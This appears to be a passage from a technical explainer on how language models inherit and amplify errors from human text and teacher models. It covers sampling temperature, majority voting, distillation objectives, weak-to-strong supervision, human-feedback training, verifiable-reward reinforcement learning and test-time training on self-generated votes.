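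In the case that Yang and colleagues examine most closely, power sampling raised the typical share of correct solutions from 43% to 46%. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer went from leading it by 13 percentage points to trailing it by 7. As with "No" in the sugar example, the support for the correct answer came from several moderately probable texts, and sharpening favoured a single very probable one. The researchers reweighted existing samples instead of drawing new ones, and with only eight samples, a single one may often have decided the result. Their remedy, which limits how much weight any solution can gain, beat the plain vote by at most 1.5 points.

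### Errors that remain

If a model had learned how Stieger and Reips's volunteers answered the bat-and-ball puzzle, it would be right 28% of the time with one sample and about 7% of the time with a vote among 11 samples. Power sampling would not help either, because "10 cents" is also the most probable text. Asking the model to write out its working might help because it changes the context, not how the model selects an answer. People who write out the algebra are presumably right more often than people who answer at once.

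Changing how an answer is chosen from a model's outputs therefore doesn't remove errors the outputs share, like this one, and rewarding the model in training for giving the winning answers would train it to make those errors.

The right answer is often among the samples. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a single sample from the base model solved 10% of 120 AIME problems on average, while at least one of 16 samples was right on 30%. If the answers were computer programs or formal proofs, tests or a proof checker could identify a correct one even if it appeared only once. A vote would usually discard an answer that appeared only once, because voting ranks answers only by how common they are.

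## Students trained on the outputs of a fallible teacher

Developers mostly use distillation to get a small student model that performs nearly as well as its larger teacher. Distillation also makes copied mistakes easier to study. Researchers can't choose how often people err, but they can build a teacher with a known error rate and decide which of its outputs the student is trained on.

A student trained on all of its teacher's outputs usually makes the teacher's mistakes about as often as the teacher does. It can still end up more accurate than the teacher if the teacher's errors are random or if the student already has information that the teacher lacks.

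### Which outputs pass on the errors

*Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026) reports that the final answer was wrong in 5.0% of the examples a teacher model wrote for one set of mathematics problems and in 11.7% of those it wrote for another. Suppose a teacher is wrong 10% of the time. Its errors might be random, with a 10% chance of a mistake on every question, or fixed, so that it gets one question in ten wrong and gives the same wrong answer every time. The table gives the error rate of a student that learns its training data perfectly.

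| What the student learns from | Random errors, student samples at T = 1 | Random errors, student gives its most probable answer | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Many sampled answers per question | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| The teacher's greedy answers | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Correct answers only | 0% | 0% | Unknown |

When a teacher gets a question wrong every time, only filtering its answers for correctness keeps the student from learning the error. But the filter also removes every example of that question, so the student's accuracy on it depends on what it can work out from the other questions.

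Students are often trained on just one sampled answer per question. A student that memorizes these answers will always be wrong where the sample happened to be wrong, so random errors become fixed. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that language models trained this way reproduced little of their teacher's variability. On prompts where the teacher's answers varied more, the variation in the student's answers rose only about a fifth as much.

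Copying a teacher can help a student even if it picks up some of the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared small networks trained with and without a teacher to classify jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. Distillation, or training on the teacher's outputs, removed many more mistakes than it added. But on the jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes.

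### Forward and reverse divergence

When the student receives full probabilities, training usually minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. The result depends on which distribution comes first. If p_T(y) and p_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token y, then

forward KL = Σ_y p_T(y) ln[p_T(y) / p_S(y)]

reverse KL = Σ_y p_S(y) ln[p_S(y) / p_T(y)].

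*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that minimizing forward KL is equivalent to ordinary training on the teacher's samples. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving a low probability to any output that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalizes a student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, but penalizes it little for leaving out likely ones.

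Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. A student that gives the wrong answer only 0.1% of the time has a forward KL of 0.37 and a reverse KL of 0.10. As the student's probability for the wrong answer falls to zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never exceeds 0.11. Forward KL therefore penalises the student heavily for leaving out the teacher's occasional mistake, while reverse KL penalises it only slightly.

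*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes forward KL as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking", where a mode is one of the teacher's main answers. But both divergences are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. The choice between them matters when the student is too small to match the teacher or training stops early.

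### Training on the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student also learns from situations that its own mistakes create. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives the reverse-KL version, which minimizes the average over the student's own answers y of

Σ_t KL(p_S(·|x, y_<t) ‖ p_T(·|x, y_<t)),

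where x is the prompt and y_<t is what the student has written before token t.

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this passes on a teacher's errors. They trained teachers to leave the last item off an eight-item list about 20% of the time, a mistake the students almost never made. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the students' error rate. The on-policy runs lasted 42 training steps.

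| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Training on teacher's samples | On-policy, forward KL | On-policy, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters from 4 billion | 19.4% | +19.8 | +13.4 | under +0.05 |
| Llama, 3 billion from 8 billion | 21.8% | +19.2 | +19.6 | 0 |
| Olmo, 7 billion from 32 billion | 20.8% | +20.0 | +23.4 | 0 |

Students trained on the teacher's samples had almost exactly its error rate, as the arithmetic predicts. Those trained with reverse KL barely learned the error.

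Reverse KL seems to teach the error too slowly for students to pick it up, because the size of each update depends on how likely the student already is to make the mistake. If the student makes it 0.07% of the time and the teacher 20%, forward KL initially pushes the student towards the error about 50 times as hard as reverse KL does. When Li and colleagues increased the size of the reverse-KL update at that one decision and changed nothing else, the students learned the error.

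Reverse KL delays errors such as stopping early more than it blocks them. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 runs made this mistake at the teacher's rate. Students that began by making it in about one sample in a thousand picked it up within the original 42 steps. Greedy decoding did not reveal the mistake in the Qwen3 students, because stopping early was never their most probable choice. An audit has to sample the student's outputs to find errors like this.

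For long tasks, on-policy training has a further advantage over recordings. If an expert makes a random error at 10% of steps, only about one in 200 recordings of a 50-step task is free of errors, so the recordings hardly ever show what to do late in a task that has gone well. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of recordings needed to match an error-free expert grows exponentially with the task's length. If the same error-prone expert can instead be asked what to do in positions that the student has reached, the number grows only with the square of the length. The main proofs assume that the frequency and form of the expert's errors are known, though the paper also covers some cases where they aren't.

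The teacher's advice gets worse once the student has gone wrong. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) took 85 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve, and had the teacher continue them from various points. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When asked to point out mistakes instead, the teacher remained as precise as before.

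### Removing the wrong answers

Discarding the teacher's wrong answers has helped surprisingly little for reasoning problems. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for a small reasoning model. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement.

Some researchers even found that filtering out incorrect solutions did harm. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for one trained on only the 421 correct solutions. The gap amounts to two of the exam's 30 problems, and the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) made a more direct comparison by training some models only on solutions with correct final answers and others only on solutions with incorrect ones.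 The models trained on incorrect answers improved nearly as much as those trained on correct ones.

A student can learn to give right answers from examples whose answers are all wrong. A long solution contains thousands of tokens, and the final answer is only a few of them. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that many solutions with wrong answers contain correct steps and sensible ways of dividing up a problem. It also found that students could learn more from such solutions, when a model had written them, than from correct solutions written by people, apparently because the model's solutions were closer to how the student already wrote. According to *Hint Tuning*, filtering out solutions with wrong final answers mostly removes long attempts at hard problems, which are the ones a student most needs to see.

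Filtering may work better when the student has to learn the answer itself. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher was shown the correct diagnosis before writing each explanation, which contaminated some of the explanations. The teacher's own accuracy was 15.5%. A student trained on all the explanations reached 17.2%, which was not significantly better, and one trained on the filtered set reached 19.6%. Even without filtering, the correct diagnoses gave the students information that the teacher lacked when working alone.

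A filter can also miss what it is meant to catch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a teacher told to be obsessed with cats produced only sequences of numbers, yet students trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a method of further training that takes little compute, so it may not happen with every kind of distillation. Where it does happen, checking each output for mistakes would not reveal it.

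### Three ways to know more than any expert

The proof about chess players showed that a low temperature can make an imitator outperform its best demonstrator. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill denoising" and describe two other ways an imitator can do so. They tested all three with a large network of invented facts, such as the birthplaces of made-up people, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. They trained a language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about these facts.

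To test denoising, the researchers gave every expert the same chance of being right about each fact. An expert who was wrong about a fact believed another answer of the same type, such as a different country. When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts, the model trained on their outputs answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

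On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the truth and the other 80 are scattered over many wrong answers. But with only five experts, none would know the truth for about a third of the facts (0.8^5), and the answers would tie on many of the rest.

The second route, "skill selection", works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of chemical ones, and a chemist has the reverse accuracy. Each averages 60% over both subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples at temperature 1 will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. This doesn't require voting, because the better-informed person wrote most of the text on each subject.

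For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both this way only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a|x) is the share of the text about x that comes from a. On average, whoever knows more about a question must also write more about it.

The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept to their own areas. An expert with accuracy s in an area mentioned a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α), so at lower α, experts wrote more about things they didn't know well. For example, if a fact has one specialist, who always mentions it, and 99 other people who are right about it 1% of the time, then at α = 1 the others together mention it about once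 for each mention by the specialist. At α = 0.8, they mention it about 21 times, and the model has to rely on their answers differing from each other.

"Skill generalization" means answering questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a singer was born, and another might know who governs that town, but neither could name the governor of the singer's birthplace. The experts in this test made no false statements, so the model only had to combine facts. It trained on up to 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert did know, and then answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts. Guessing from word associations would have scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, accuracy rose above 60%. This step splits each question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

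### Labels that are wrong at random

Image classifiers can learn to be accurate even when most of their training labels are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits using 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. The best network was still 91% accurate.

A random label is right one time in ten. So on average, among 101 labels for an image, the right digit appears 11 times and each wrong digit 10 times. That small lead is enough because the test counts only the network's most probable label. A network that matched these frequencies and then sampled its answers would be right only about 11% of the time.

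The networks also learned the right digits when the errors favoured particular wrong ones, as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any wrong label. But they needed more data when more of the labels were random. A network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000 with 50. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that evenly spread errors don't lower the accuracy a network can eventually reach if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories. For ten digits the limit is 90%, the point at which the correct label stops being the most common.

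The wrong labels in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, whereas a teacher model's errors usually depend on the input. If the teacher mistakes every seven with a crossbar for a four, "four" is the most common label for such images, and more data will only reinforce the mistake in the student.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what might happen when people supervise models much more capable than they are, using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model, acting as teacher, first learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples. The researchers used those labels to train the student, a strong model that had already learned a great deal from predicting text. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers.

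They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

In a test on photographs, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. A high PGR does not necessarily mean high accuracy. Another student in this test was only 60.7% accurate, but its PGR was 57.8% because its model reached 63.7% when trained on correct answers.

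The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

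These students already have much of the ability the task requires, so the labels mainly specify which task to do, and the students do more than imitate their teacher. If a strong model can already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, it may fit a weak model's labels more easily by using that distinction than by learning to reproduce the weak model's odd mistakes.

### When the student copies the errors

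Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, training on the weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero. They saw this starting to happen when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

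Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Suppose a teacher labels 70 out of 100 examples correctly and the student agrees with it on 80. At least 10 of those 80 labels must be wrong, so the student copied at least a third of the teacher's 30 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

One remedy added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is a form of sharpening, so it depends on the student's first guess being better than the teacher's. When student and teacher were similar in ability, it made little difference or did harm.

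The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher a subset of the student's internal features, which made the teacher's mistakes easy for the student to reproduce, and the student hardly improved on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's labels with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they made the labels wrong for the longest questions, and the student quickly learned that rule.

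Later theoretical work on simple models finds the same limits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a linear model in which a student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a middle range. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it learns the teacher's noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

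Students can improve greatly on their teachers in some cases. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes a case in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter. But *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out only its teacher's noise and is still limited by anything the teacher cannot represent. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds larger gains when teacher and student are less alike.

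Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a larger model using a small Qwen model as its supervisor. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents recovered 97% within five days. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct answers influenced which methods they kept, much as success in the simulator influenced which autopilots Sammut's team kept. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

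Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Their strong models had little training in predicting a weaker model's mistakes and were bad at copying them. A model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict what people say, including their mistakes, so it may learn a human supervisor's mistakes far more easily.

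## Human feedback and reinforcement learning after imitation

People can supervise a model by judging its answers as well as by writing answers for it to copy. Unlike imitation, their judgments give the model information about which answers are better. Training on these judgments can make the right answer common even when most people get the question wrong, which lowering the temperature can't do. But if the judges share the mistake, training makes it even more common.

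### From preferences to probabilities

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on examples of helpful answers. As Wagner and Abend point out, this step uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it is still imitation, but of more carefully chosen texts. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and human raters choose the ones they prefer.

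A separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters choose it 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

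If only the score counted, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. The reward model can also be wrong, especially about text unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the standard objective. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

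Σ_y π(y)r(y) − β·KL(π‖p),

where p is the model before this step and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = p(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the objective into β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and by Gibbs' inequality the second is at its best when π equals π*. Allie's search weighted chess moves in the same way, with the expected result of the game as the reward.

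### Rewarding the truth or the mistake

Lowering the temperature raises the odds between two answers to a power, so the more common answer stays ahead. A reward multiplies the odds by e^((r_1 − r_2)/β), which can make the less common answer the more likely one. Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly and 60% make the same mistake. The table shows what happens to a model that has learned these frequencies, with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 or 0.

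| | Right answer | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Reward for the right answer | 83% | 17% |
| Reward for the mistake | 8% | 92% |

In the third row, the right answer has a weight of 0.4 × e² = 2.96, compared with 0.6 for the mistake. The same reward would raise the accuracy of a model imitating Stieger and Reips's volunteers on the bat-and-ball puzzle from 28% to about 74%.

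Real raters disagree. Suppose that 60% of the original writers made a mistake and 60% of raters prefer it to the right answer. By the reward model's formula, the mistake then scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points more than the right answer. With β = 0.5, its probability rises from 60% to 77%, the same effect as lowering the temperature to one-third. So feedback from people who are no better informed than the original writers works like sharpening. Feedback corrects a shared mistake only if people recognize the right answer more often than they produce it.

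### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the version trained further with human feedback was noticeably less well calibrated.

Sharpening a model's probabilities can make it overconfident. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its most likely answer on a set of two-option questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. At a temperature of one-third, the answer's probability rises to 93%, but it is still right only 70% of the time. Training on correct labels can reduce much of this overconfidence, as Xie and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B.

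### Variety

Many prompts, such as a request for a joke, have many good answers. Feedback can still push a model towards a few of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters favour familiar text, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p(y),

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model finds likely. Putting this into the solution above gives

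π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)·e^(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally good answers, this is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). For the imaginary raters who preferred the mistake 60% of the time, α = 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether α is positive using 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to judge the more predictable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. These estimates can't be used directly in the temperature formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. Predictable text may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

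Much of the lost variety seems to be recoverable. A model asked directly to name a US state may repeatedly output California or Texas. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the 50 states were close to how often the states appeared in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, it brought the amounts donated closer to those of real people.

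### The one-word census

The loss of variety also makes different companies' models resemble each other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The first versions covered 44 models. The October 2026 version covers 105, and each model answers each prompt up to eight times. Models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. When asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

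People's answers vary much more than models' do. In 20 categories for which psychologists had recorded people's first answers, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but models named it in 3 of 828 answers.

Parikh compared the models' answers with these people's answers in 14 categories, counting only each model's most frequent answer. The two groups shared a top answer in just 5 categories. Sharpening would leave the same answer on top, so the models' answers are not simply a sharpened version of these people's answers. But the people were American students from around 2004, and their habits may differ from those of the people who wrote the training text.

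Human feedback may not be the main cause of the uniformity. Parikh tested open models for which the developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models changed as follows:

| Stage | Share matching |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After training on preferences | 58% |
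| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Fine-tuning made by far the largest difference, as it did in two smaller models. Part of that difference came from the model learning to answer the question at all. But among a handful of the most popular answers in each category, the base model already gave the highest probability to the overall favourite in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning left that figure unchanged. Fine-tuning mostly concentrated probability on answers that were already ahead. One exception is "serendipity", which the base model never produced in 199 attempts and the fine-tuned model produced 14% of the time.

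Findings from one-word answers may not apply to longer texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and notes that preference training has reduced variety in other studies.

Reasoning before answering also makes models more alike. Of 25 models in the census that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. This agrees with Althoubi's finding about wrong answers.

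### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can replace human raters by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on what people commonly believe, provided that the answer key or tests are right. But it usually covers only the result, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer also receives a reward of 1.

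A common version of this training has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for how strongly training pushes towards or away from attempt i:

(r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

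According to the formula for the ideal solution π*, with β = 0.05 a reward of 1 would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. In practice, training can reinforce a right answer only after the model has produced it. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time. Some researchers have therefore argued that this training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

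### Counting what a model can solve

Researchers usually test that idea with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is almost 100%. After training, the model solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 has risen to 54%, while pass@128 has fallen to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model would be better for someone with a reliable checker and enough computing power for 128 attempts.

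Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

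Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns about such accidental successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved, with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one solution used correct reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is hard to pass every test by luck.

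The base models also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, though this comparison covered only two problems. By contrast, a student model distilled from a stronger teacher solved more problems than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, which suggests that the student learned something new from the teacher.

Later work found a similar trade-off in tasks that require a series of actions. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three tests that involve using software tools. In simulated online shopping, with 128 attempts at each task, the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved every time rose from 0% in the base version to 26% in the finished version, but the share it never solved rose from 12% to 44%. When a model's usual approach to a task is wrong, making its behaviour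 more consistent removes the occasional success.

The comparison covers everything developers did after the first stage of training, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the loss. Oh and colleagues also switched off the finished models' reasoning mode for the main tests. They gave only the base models a simplified way to use the tools, because this simplified method made the finished models perform worse.

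Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They regard this as sharpening because the model could already solve nearly all the problems, which also left little room for it to show a new ability.

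### Problems the model never solved before

The clearest evidence against pure sharpening comes from problems that a model always failed before training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building robot-sorting factories. They invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen a solution written in it. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If those 12,800 failures are representative, its average chance of success was probably below one in 4,000.

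Ordinary training, which gave a reward of 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise, taught the model nothing because every attempt earned 0. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with the model still solving fewer than 1% of the puzzles. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Someone who had stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't teach this skill.

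*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base version up to k = 128. Yue and colleagues took many of their trained models from the same project, so the difference in results probably comes more from the base model than from the training method.

Several studies have tested whether models can learn to combine skills:

- In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models practised reaching a target number by doing arithmetic with three or four given numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers within 32 attempts.
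- *OMEGA* (2025) found large gains on separate mathematical skills but little improvement on problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to longer chains only if the fine-tuning data had included two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.

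These results fit together if training needs some partial success to build on. Partial credit, an easier version of the problem or a few worked examples can all provide that start. Cai and colleagues tested worked examples directly. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the starting model. When they first added a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, and repeated the process three times, it rose by 9.8 points. The extra ability depended on information from outside the model, as it did with distillation.

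Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models to imitate human games from Lichess, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the reward mainly strengthened correct moves that the models were already likely to play. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that the models had almost never played, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. The models solved more puzzles at the first attempt, although the share that the larger models solved within 16 attempts hardly changed.

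### Majority votes as rewards

A model can be trained on its own majority vote when no answer key exists. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question 64 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. They trained on the test questions, without the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%.

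The trained models often beat the vote they started from. Training on questions where the vote was right can improve a model's answers to other questions, which then improves the vote.

Zuo and colleagues also point out that the rewards were more accurate than the votes. At the start of training on the AIME, the vote was right on 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers differed from each other, so they correctly earned 0 even when the vote had picked another wrong answer.

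That figure overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers give the same wrong number, 5 give the right one, and the other 49 are all wrong in different ways. The vote picks the wrong number. The 49 answers correctly get 0, so 77% of the rewards are accurate, but the only answers that training encourages are wrong.

Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in one test but 36.3% of a harder group, which suggests that it was failing for reasons other than the mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may have been cut off before they were finished. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right.

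Using majority votes to set rewards is riskier than using them to choose answers, because the model keeps what it learns from a wrong vote. In the example of a shared mistake with a 60% rate, rewarding the majority answer raises the rate to 92%, and repeating the process from the new model raises it to 99%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions.

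When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes only makes it more certain that training will reward the mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that changes the model less when the vote is close. This protects against samples that happen to miss the model's most common answer. It can't detect a confident wrong majority, and they note that detecting one generally requires information from outside the model.

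### Answers that nobody had written down

Models first trained to predict human text have also helped to find mathematical results that no human had found. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs, a computer scores them, and the model tries to improve on the best ones. FunSearch was used to look for the largest set of points on a certain kind of eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points, and the largest previously known had 496.

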